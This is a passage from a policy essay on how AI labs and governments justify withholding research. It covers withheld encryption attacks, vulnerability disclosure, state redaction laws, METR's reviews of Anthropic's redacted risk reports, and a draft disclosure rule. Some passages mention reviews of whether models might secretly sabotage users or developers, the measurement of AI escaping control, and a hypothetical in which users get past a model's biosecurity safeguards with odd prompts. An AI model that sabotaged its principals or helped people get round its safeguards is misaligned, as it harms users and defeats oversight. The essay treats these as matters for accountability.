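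Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepted caution about disclosure when defenders need time to prepare, but she objected to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued that people come to trust encryption after it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest make the same argument.

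Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement to defend continued research. In her article, she also credits open inquiry and independent peer review for much of modern cryptography's strength. The companies have not announced any independent review of the withheld findings.

A pause can still be worthwhile. If a company never finds an attack, nobody can steal it, and VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. Mowshowitz thought a pause could gain a few months to a year or two of time. But he warned that the companies would know less about what others might soon break, and that AI would keep improving during the pause. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

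Pausing the search for attacks seems harder to justify than withholding a method that already exists. Defenders can prepare for a weakness they have heard about, even without knowing the details, but they get no warning of one that only an adversary has looked for. The case for a pause would be stronger if the companies couldn't secure their findings, but outsiders can't judge whether they can.

Anthropic's lattice papers show how a short delay can work. Cryptographers had two weeks to examine the results, and the public then received the papers and an expert assessment on the same day. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) praised this process and urged commentators to wait for such disclosures, but noted that announcing the review group had fuelled speculation. It would be safer to form such a group before anyone has a result to review,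 because its existence would then reveal nothing. The lattice results were much easier to publish than the withheld findings because they posed no practical threat, but cryptographers could examine the more dangerous findings privately too.

### How the government decides whether to disclose software flaws

When a US agency discovers a software flaw that the public does not know about, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying and police work. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017, after years in which the public knew little about how it worked.

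An agency submits a flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA, which notifies the other participating agencies. Agencies with an interest in the flaw discuss whether to disclose it. A board then decides, by majority vote if its members cannot agree, and an agency that objects can appeal to senior national security officials. The board includes intelligence agencies as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want the flaw fixed.

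Under the charter, the board must consider how many people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, and whether the maker can repair it. It must also weigh the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, and the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year until the government discloses the flaw or the public learns of it some other way.

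The yearly review can change decisions. According to an unclassified report for 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws that year, including ten it had first considered in earlier years. But the report did not include the number of flaws the government kept, so readers cannot tell whether it releases nearly everything it finds or only a small part. OpenAI created a similar problem when it announced mathematical successes without giving the number of attempts.

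The process has other gaps. Its members all work for the government, and agreements with foreign governments or private companies can limit what it discloses. The charter also makes NSA responsible for flaws in cryptographic functions it has approved, although it must still submit them to the process. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention the process in their statement, so the public does not know whether the December findings went through it.

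### What the December statement is missing

The table compares the three arrangements using the four tests for a safety exception.

| Test | Voluntary review, 1981 | Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Joint statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite ground | NSA explained its objections as far as security allowed | Published list of factors, including intelligence value | Implied danger from weaknesses in existing cryptography |
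| Decision-maker who does not benefit from secrecy | The author, who wanted to publish | No, though some members have strong reasons to disclose | Unclear; the companies consulted the government |
| End to the hold | The author could publish at any time | Review every year | None announced |
| Record | No public register in the plan | Annual report, without a public count of flaws kept | A public notice that the findings exist |

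The strongest part of the joint statement is its reason for withholding. The companies said they had found a method of attacking internet encryption, and most people can understand why that might be dangerous. But they did not give separate reasons for withholding the affected algorithms, the severity, the methods and the dates. The case for secrecy is strongest for the methods, and readers cannot tell whether the companies think it is equally strong for the rest.

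The statement is weakest on when the hold on publication should end. The companies gave a deadline for protecting their own systems but none for reconsidering the secrecy. They could have promised to review it in July 2027, after their own move to the new standards, and to publish sooner if another group released the same findings. A review date would only require someone to decide again, using current evidence about how many systems remained exposed, and the companies could still withhold a dangerous method.

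The companies also did not name an independent reviewer. Cryptographers with no stake in either company could examine the findings in private, then say publicly whether the weaknesses are real, how urgently people need to act and which omissions are necessary. CIRG did something similar for the lattice papers. The reviewers would need permission to disagree with both the companies and NSA, because the companies gain publicity from a discovery that sounds too powerful to publish, and NSA may gain intelligence if the discovery stays secret.

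Even these additions would leave out the reported pauses, because a withholding register covers only finished research. To make a pause visible, a company would have to record the instruction to stop, who asked for it and when it will be reconsidered.

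## How are redactions in AI safety reports controlled today?

An AI company can usually leave its research unpublished without breaking any law. But California now requires the largest developers to publish, in some form, safety reports that explain what harm their models could do and how they try to prevent it. Developers may remove sensitive passages for listed reasons, which makes safety reports the one kind of AI publication where a duty to publish already comes with a written exception.

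### What the rules let a company remove

California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

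A developer that redacts one of these documents has to follow three rules:

1. The redaction must be necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law.
2. The published version must describe what kind of material is missing and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows.
3. The developer must keep the missing material for five years.

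Suppose a developer removes 40 questions it used to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and explains that they would show an attacker which steps are hardest. A reader could accept that reason and still ask why the model's overall score is missing. The explanation serves much the same purpose as a Vaughn index, but readers can get it without a lawsuit.

California's rule is more specific than the companies' own promises to publish, but its exception covers more than safety. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the law as allowing redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The trade secret exception allows secrecy for private benefit, which OpenAI's early mission page had ruled out.

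The developer is also the first to judge whether a redaction is necessary, and the law doesn't require it to send the full text to anyone. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may restrain companies more. A developer that cut the bad results from a report and left the good ones could violate this ban even if the bad results were a real trade secret.

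New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely tracks California's law in many respects.

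The original act was stricter about redaction. It required developers to make unredacted copies of their safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. That is a good rule because officials who can read both versions can tell whether a company removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. The March amendments substantially rewrote the act, so developers can't rely on the original wording to know what the state will require of them in January.

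The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most powerful models, without redactions unless a national security law requires them. They must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

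Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, is binding. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is a much more serious threat than California's penalty. In practice, EU officials can check a redaction against the original, and California's rules give readers a better explanation of it, but neither system gives the public both.

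The federal government may override the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions President Trump's executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the government can challenge the law in court or ask Congress to replace it. Congress had not passed such a replacement when Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and Cooley described the states as leading US regulation in the absence of a federal law.

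### Reports that come late or leave evidence out

A company can keep evidence from the public without redacting it, by delaying publication. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 but published the first model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety, about three weeks later. It published more detail on the safety tests at the end of April. TIME reported that in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

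In the Seoul promise, companies agreed to be open about how they assessed and managed risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to share what they couldn't publish with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. Google could have tried to use this exception to justify withholding some details. Instead, it described the early release as experimental, and later told TIME that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

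The lawmakers had the better argument. People were already using the model and were exposed to any risks it carried, whatever Google called the release. During the weeks without a report, critics also had no redactions, or reasons for them, to examine. California's law now requires the report no later than the release. It would probably cover an "experimental" release too, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

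The law requires less public disclosure about models a company uses only internally. A large developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't have to publish that summary.

Omitting evidence from a report is harder to detect than redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how staff used the models, and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude the rest. California's law calls for summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can avoid explaining redactions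 by writing a less detailed summary.

### Who reviews Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Version 3, introduced in February 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports. In some circumstances, it also requires a public review by outside experts, who see the report with few or no redactions.

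Anthropic wrote this policy and can rewrite it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change from inside the company since February 2025. He called the revision a long and effortful process and denied that the company could revise its policy "anytime". A slow process discourages casual changes, but a company that has decided to publish less can still change its policy, and California's attorney general may not be able to stop it.

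METR was already reviewing Anthropic's redactions before version 3 took effect. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on whether its models might secretly work against their users or developers. In a review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. METR could therefore tell readers that a redaction was reasonable without revealing the redacted text.

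Such a review is much more useful if the company can't edit the reviewer's conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for a company to review a public evaluation that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

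In the summer of 2026, Anthropic still had the right to block a METR review or redact any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed some wording and details but no conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but less so about the arrangement, because a reviewer who knows that a company can block a report may write it more cautiously.

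In October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto over reports by a team of METR staff. Six of them now work in its offices with access much like an employee's, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require narrow redactions of certain sensitive findings (Boero, 2026; EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

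OpenAI announced its own terms in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's wording is more restrictive than OpenAI's, since nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company is confidential. The effect of OpenAI's power to request a delay also depends on what happens when an assessor refuses, and an assessor that needs the company's permission to return next year may find it hard to do so. But OpenAI has spread the work over four organizations, so it would be more noticeable if only one of them kept having trouble publishing.

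### The assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

The most important test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. This matters because a company whose models improve each other quickly may have little time to notice a danger and respond.

Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff worked inside the company, putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. They conducted about 15 staff interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without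 that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. At 1.3 times, a company makes about 16 months' worth of earlier progress in a year.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table below lists the published findings beside the redacted evidence, using the accounts by Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in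 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Question | What readers learned | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier rate; scores on a combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Key intermediate measures |
| What is causing it? | AI, for perhaps 80% of the speed-up; not faster growth in training compute | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
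| Will it continue? | METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration; AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important work on its own | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts |

The benchmark figures are the most useful to readers, but they leave a lot of room for disagreement. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR got 1.4 times the earlier rate when it included models from all developers. It said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Someone who distrusted METR's judgement and used only the published numbers could conclude that the rate of progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled.

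The redactions in the last row do the most harm. A government deciding how urgently to act needs to know whether the acceleration will continue, but readers got METR's conclusion on that question with hardly any of the reasoning. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other researchers might have interpreted it differently.

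Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, made a more general version of this argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She thought it was premature to talk of auditing AI companies because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Accountants can check a company's books in private because their profession agrees on what the books should show, but AI evaluators have no such agreement yet and are unlikely to reach one if each sees evidence that the others can't.

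Besides making redactions, Anthropic also cut part of the assessment itself. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, as Bot Mutiny noted. The check concerned the company's priorities, and its result could have embarrassed Anthropic or reassured its critics. Readers know about the cancelled check only because METR disclosed it.

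Access to private documents let METR correct the public record. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The unpublished version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, the company's best estimate was slightly under two and it suspected that the true figure was lower, but it also considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

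Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because the company's best estimate was below two, but the doubt that the sentence left out would not have helped a rival build anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

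### Safety, competition or both?

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This can be a safety reason because of the race between developers that Bostrom described. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called on companies to slow down, so the company did not invent the worry for METR's report. But the information would also help competitors win Anthropic's customers.

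Only weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had separated the two reasons. It said the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive", and gave compute and training information as examples of the commercial kind. The phrase about accelerating other developers covers both reasons, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have made any particular cut for safety alone.

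Safety probably justifies some of the redactions better than others. Estimates of algorithmic progress might show a rival which lines of research have paid off. A forecast of a future model's abilities need not reveal any method, although it could push rivals to spend more to keep up. Anthropic gave a single reason for all the redactions. California's redaction rules don't apply either, because they cover documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and this report was METR's.

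Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. That trade-off is the best argument for Anthropic's position. The company gave METR unusually detailed data on how it trains its models, and it might have shared much less if it had expected the data to become public. A ban on commercial redactions could therefore leave evaluators with less information. Mowshowitz still thought Congress should see the full report, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

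On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the unredacted report, and Anthropic refused on December 4. Replying for the company, White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and that releasing it could accelerate other developers. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

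In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also thought the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

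Byrne's second request is a good test of Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy, the danger of speeding up rivals. His committee doesn't build AI models, so letting its members read the report would speed up another developer only if someone leaked it. Anthropic could reduce that risk by showing them the report in a secure room without giving them a copy, or by starting with the forecasts and the analysis of bottlenecks and holding back the technical measures. If it refused even this limited access, its stated reason would explain much less of the secrecy than it has claimed.

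## How could a lab write and apply the rule so that the exception stays narrow?

Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers, which protected both the public and the company's sales. A promise to publish is easier to trust if the lab has to say whether it is withholding research to protect the public or its sales.

A lab could write such a promise using the ten clauses proposed in the table. Each adapts something that a government, court, journal or company has already tried.

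| | Draft clause | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lab publishes all finished research, including findings about its own products, unless it withholds material under this rule. Research is finished when its authors submit a complete draft. | NSDD-189's default for fundamental research |
| 2 | The lab may withhold material for safety only if publishing it would significantly help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; attack computer systems or encryption that many people rely on; defeat an AI model's safeguards in order to do either; or train much more capable AI models, provided the lab does not use the method itself. A serious danger missing from this list justifies one hold of 60 days. | The closed list of subjects for classification; Anthropic's weapons threshold |
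| 3 | Embarrassment, competition and policy advocacy are never safety grounds, and reviewers may not soften findings for these reasons. | The forbidden purposes of classification |
| 4 | Before withholding anything, the reviewer writes down who could use it, what new harm they could do, and how soon others are likely to find it. | The official's duty to be able to describe the damage |
| 5 | The reviewer withholds the least that would prevent the harm, and gives vetted researchers access to that part if this is safe. | The *Vaughn* index; tiered access |
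| 6 | The reviewer has no role in products, sales, communications or policy, and needs an outside expert's agreement to extend a hold. | Journal editors, who don't employ the authors |
| 7 | If the reviewer does not decide within 30 days of receiving a draft, the authors may publish it. Checks for accuracy, patents and confidential data run during the same 30 days. | Automatic declassification when an agency misses its one-year deadline |
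| 8 | Every hold ends on a fixed date, at most 90 days away if someone can repair the weakness and 12 months away if nobody can. The lab then publishes the material unless the reviewer makes the case again. | Deadlines for disclosing software flaws |
| 9 | Authors may appeal to a panel of outsiders, which decides within 30 days and whose majority binds the lab. | The classification appeals panel |
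| 10 | Within a week, the lab enters every hold, every cut a reviewer requested and every order to stop a study in a public register, with the ground, the decision-maker and any end date. If an entry would itself be dangerous, the lab publishes a hash and gives the details to an outside auditor. | The *Vaughn* index; public lists of unpublished software flaws |

A lab could reasonably choose somewhat different time limits. The exact limits matter less than choosing them before the lab has a particular paper to withhold.

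### Policies that start from secrecy

Some AI safety organizations have published rules for their own research, but mainly to keep dangerous ideas from spreading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, introduced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default research" in its *2018 update* (2018). MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). He expected such decisions to usually depend on a specific safety benefit.

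MIRI's policy was honest, since nobody could mistake it for a promise to publish. But under that policy a result stays secret if nobody acts, and busy or uncertain people often don't act. Clause 1 reverses this, so that anyone who wants to keep a result secret has to act.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is more detailed. Conjecture, an AI safety company, wanted to avoid helping others build very capable AI sooner. Its policy covers only that danger and explicitly excludes public relations and reputational risks. This is a much more definite reason for withholding research than "safety concerns", and clause 3 uses the same exclusion.

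Conjecture's policy makes it easier to make a project secret than to publish it later. Anyone at the company can ask to make a new project secret, and the person in charge of the policy must justify refusing. To publish a secret project, the company must first reclassify it as "private", which requires that person and every project member to agree. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must then agree to publication. If each of a project's ten members has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to publication, all ten will agree only about 35% of the time.

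Conjecture used similar arithmetic to argue for telling few people. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, there is a 21% chance that nobody leaks one. That is a good reason to limit who knows a dangerous result, but the same arithmetic makes it a bad idea to require unanimous approval before releasing a harmless one, since a single objection would block it.

Conjecture had made no general promise to publish, and it thought a leak could contribute to a catastrophe, so its caution suited its purpose. It planned to review the policy every quarter, though it set no dates for reconsidering individual secrets. A lab that does promise to publish could still follow Conjecture in keeping a list of the people who know about each secret project, and in expecting staff, when asked directly, to admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why.

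### Who should review a paper

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. It said researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power used, and should discuss those consequences with colleagues. It said research leaders should review risks earlier and commend people who identify them. It also recommended that conferences and journals check whether authors had considered the consequences of their work, and set up a separate process for judging whether a paper was too dangerous.

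The last recommendation is the most useful for a lab. Someone who can tell whether an experiment is sound may know little about weapons or computer crime, so Partnership on AI wanted experts from several fields to assess the danger. It also wanted them to look for ways to publish a risky paper in some form, such as redacting part of it or giving only vetted people access to the code. It thought such restrictions should be rare.

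Partnership on AI warned against relying only on the authors' own account of the risks, because authors may leave things out if they expect a frank account to stop their paper from being published. Clause 4 therefore requires the reviewer to write the account of the harm. The authors should still be able to read and correct it, since they know the work best.

The recommendations are weaker on commercial pressure. Partnership on AI suggested that authors disclose any edits their company made, but did not settle how to enforce this. Under clause 10, the lab would have to record such edits. If Google had followed this clause in 2020, readers of the paper on recommendation systems would have known that the company had asked for changes to its tone.

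Partnership on AI also listed features that might call for closer scrutiny, such as a major departure from existing AI designs or the ability to imitate people. The list is a sensible way to choose papers for review, but it would be a bad basis for withholding them because it would cover much of the field's most interesting research. A lab needs a narrower list, like clause 2, to decide what to withhold.

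An employee reviewer may not be neutral even when product managers have no part in the decision, because many employees of AI companies own shares and the company can promote or dismiss all of them. The draft rule therefore lets an employee impose a short hold but requires an outsider's agreement to extend it.

### Deadlines that take effect automatically

Project Zero adopted its deadlines because open-ended secrecy had worked badly. For more than a decade, its researchers had let software makers decide when to reveal a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Under the team's later rule, the maker has 90 days to release a fix, and the team publishes any flaw still unfixed at the deadline. If the maker fixes it in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. A maker that commits to release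 a fix within 14 days after the deadline may get that extra time.

By July 2025, makers had met the deadline for fixing 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws reported after the team introduced the 14-day extension in February 2015.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed during the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |
| **Total** | **1,927** | **100%** |

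Google gave a longer extension in ten of 2,103 cases, or about 0.5%. The longest was 216 days, for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws. This is good evidence that an exception to a deadline can stay small for years. Google Project Zero also reported that one maker's response time improved by 40% over seven years. The evidence that the deadline caused faster repairs is weaker, because there was no comparable group of flaws without a deadline.

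A lab can't copy this arrangement unchanged, because Project Zero usually sets deadlines for other companies and gains recognition by publishing. A lab that withholds its own paper is more like the software maker, which would often prefer to wait. Clause 7 therefore gives the right to publish to the paper's authors, who have the most reason to use it.

A recipe for a weapon could go online if the reviewer falls ill, so the lab can appoint a deputy. Either of them can delay publication by writing a paragraph that explains the danger and sets an end date. If nobody at the lab can write that paragraph in 30 days, the danger is probably not very clear.

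Automatic publication at the end of a hold is riskier. Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because most attackers need several flaws to build a working attack and could replace any one of them. That argument doesn't apply to instructions for making a pathogen. Clause 8 therefore lets the reviewer renew a hold, but only with a new written account of the harm and an outsider's agreement. If the rule had applied to the cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, a hold starting that day would have come up for review by March 5, 2027. The companies could then have asked to renew it because they were still replacing their own encryption.

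Open-ended exceptions can weaken a deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which sets its 30- and 45-day limits from January 2027, allows a 14-day extension when a maker is progressing with a repair. It also lets the company adjust deadlines in "extenuating circumstances", including when a repair is exceptionally complex. The company promises to explain such adjustments "as appropriate". Some repairs are that complex, but a reader can't tell in advance how long the company will wait.

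Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* criticized similar exceptions in the earlier 90-day policy. About three weeks after Anthropic launched a public ledger of the flaws its models had found, ten flaws had passed the 90-day limit undisclosed. The company may have had good reasons, but it didn't give them in the ledger. A lab that extends a hold should have to enter the new date and the reason before the old date passes.

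### What to put in the register

Software security also has registers that a lab could copy. Willis (2025) announced that Google's Project Zero would publish four facts within about a week of reporting a flaw: who received the report, which product it affects, the date of the report and the deadline. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* has a separate table for flaws that miss the deadline. On November 3, 2026, that table contained six flaws, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and outsiders have more reason to trust a register that includes its owner's failures.

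Before Anthropic tells a software maker about a flaw, the entry in its public ledger contains only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's status and severity after sending the report, and the software's name when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the page with a note. Anthropic says the ledger had 7,349 entries by November 2, 2026.

For most withheld papers, a lab should follow Project Zero's example and publish a general subject and an end date, which will reveal little. The approach in Anthropic's ledger suits the few results whose existence is dangerous to reveal. But the dates in that ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it first posted the hash. A lab should also show the posting date, because outsiders can confirm only that one.

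### Trade secrets under their own name

A company that sells AI models will want to keep some methods from its competitors. If its rule makes no allowance for this, managers will be tempted to describe commercial secrets as dangerous. It would be better to permit them openly, in a separate exception:

> The lab may withhold a technical method that gives its products a commercial advantage. It must record the hold as commercial, withhold only what it needs to protect the advantage, and reconsider the hold every six months. It may not use this exception for findings about the harm AI does or for ways to prevent it.

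The lab would have to give one ground for each item it withholds. If danger alone would justify withholding a method, the lab can record a safety hold, but the hold must end when the danger does. To continue withholding the method after that, the lab would have to record a new commercial hold, and everyone could see that the reason had changed. Authors could also use the appeal in clause 9 to argue that a commercial hold covers too much or that the lab has given the wrong ground.

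Industry guidance often mixes safety and commercial reasons for withholding information. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends keeping details of some biological training data private. It cites misuse, proprietary concerns and the risk of drawing attention to dangerous material, without saying whether any one of these would be enough to justify withholding the details.

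Methods that speed up AI development are the hardest to classify. Conjecture presumed that any new technique for training models faster was dangerous to reveal. But a lab that withholds such a technique as too dangerous and then trains its own models with it gains a business advantage over its rivals. Under clause 2, a lab can withhold the technique on safety grounds only if it doesn't use the technique itself.

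A careful lab might object that it needs to use the technique to stay ahead of reckless competitors, and Bostrom's argument about races gives this objection some support. The draft rule would still let the lab withhold the technique, but as a trade secret rather than under the safety exception, because outsiders can't easily tell a careful leader from one that only claims to be careful.

A lab could also publish very little and record nearly everything it withholds as commercial. But if the register showed 40 commercial holds and two for safety, readers would see that safety was not the lab's main reason for withholding research.

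### Three invented papers

Suppose the authors of three papers submit complete drafts on March 1, 2027. The reviewer has until March 31 to decide on each.

**An interpretability method that makes training cheaper.** In this paper, interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, describe a way to trace a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it. The method also identifies examples the model can no longer learn from, and skipping them cuts the cost of training by a quarter.

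A manager asks the reviewer to withhold the whole paper on safety grounds, because a reckless developer could use the saving to build a more powerful model. The reviewer finds that the lab plans to use the technique in its next model, so clause 2 rules out a safety hold. The manager's claim would be doubtful even if the lab gave up the technique. Cutting the cost by a quarter lets a developer do about a third more training for the same money, which is unlikely to produce a *much* more capable model.

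The manager then asks for a commercial hold. The reviewer agrees to withhold the procedure for skipping examples, its code and the cost figures. The lab must still publish the tracing method, because it could help other developers find out why their models misbehave. A clever reader may work out the saving from the published part, but that would only shorten the lab's head start.

**A test showing that a model helps with a dangerous task.** Researchers ask volunteers with little training in biology to plan one stage of making a pathogen, without any laboratory work. Volunteers who use the lab's model, which is already on sale, do much better than those who use only a search engine. Some of the volunteers using the model get past its safeguards with unusually worded prompts.

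The reviewer separates the paper into parts. The overall result would help policymakers and be of little practical use to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum generally recommends publishing such findings, along with the volunteers' level of expertise, the study's limitations, and the model's name if the model is already public. But it also recommends waiting until developers have fixed any weakness the findings would help people exploit. The lab's engineers need three weeks to block the prompts, so the reviewer holds the whole paper until March 31.

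The prompts may also work on other companies' models, so the lab sends them to those companies and withholds them from the public for 90 days. The list of steps where volunteers most needed help is the remaining danger, and no software update can fix it. The reviewer withholds the list for 12 months and lets vetted biosecurity researchers apply to see it. The forum's guidance similarly suggests sharing a specific weakness more widely after it is repaired or after a preset period, such as 12 months.

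An executive then asks the lab to leave out the overall result because it would worry customers. Clause 3 forbids this. The result belongs in the paper because it lets readers judge how serious the problem is.

Suppose the lab's economists compare companies that bought its customer-service software with similar companies that did not, and find that the buyers cut more junior jobs than the others did. The communications team wants to delay publication until the lab can announce a retraining programme, and the policy team fears that legislators will use the study to support a new tax.

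Neither concern involves a danger listed in clause 2, and clause 3 forbids citing either as a safety ground. The commercial exception doesn't apply either, since it excludes findings about harm. The reviewer can ask the authors to remove the names of customers who supplied data in confidence, as long as the results stay the same.

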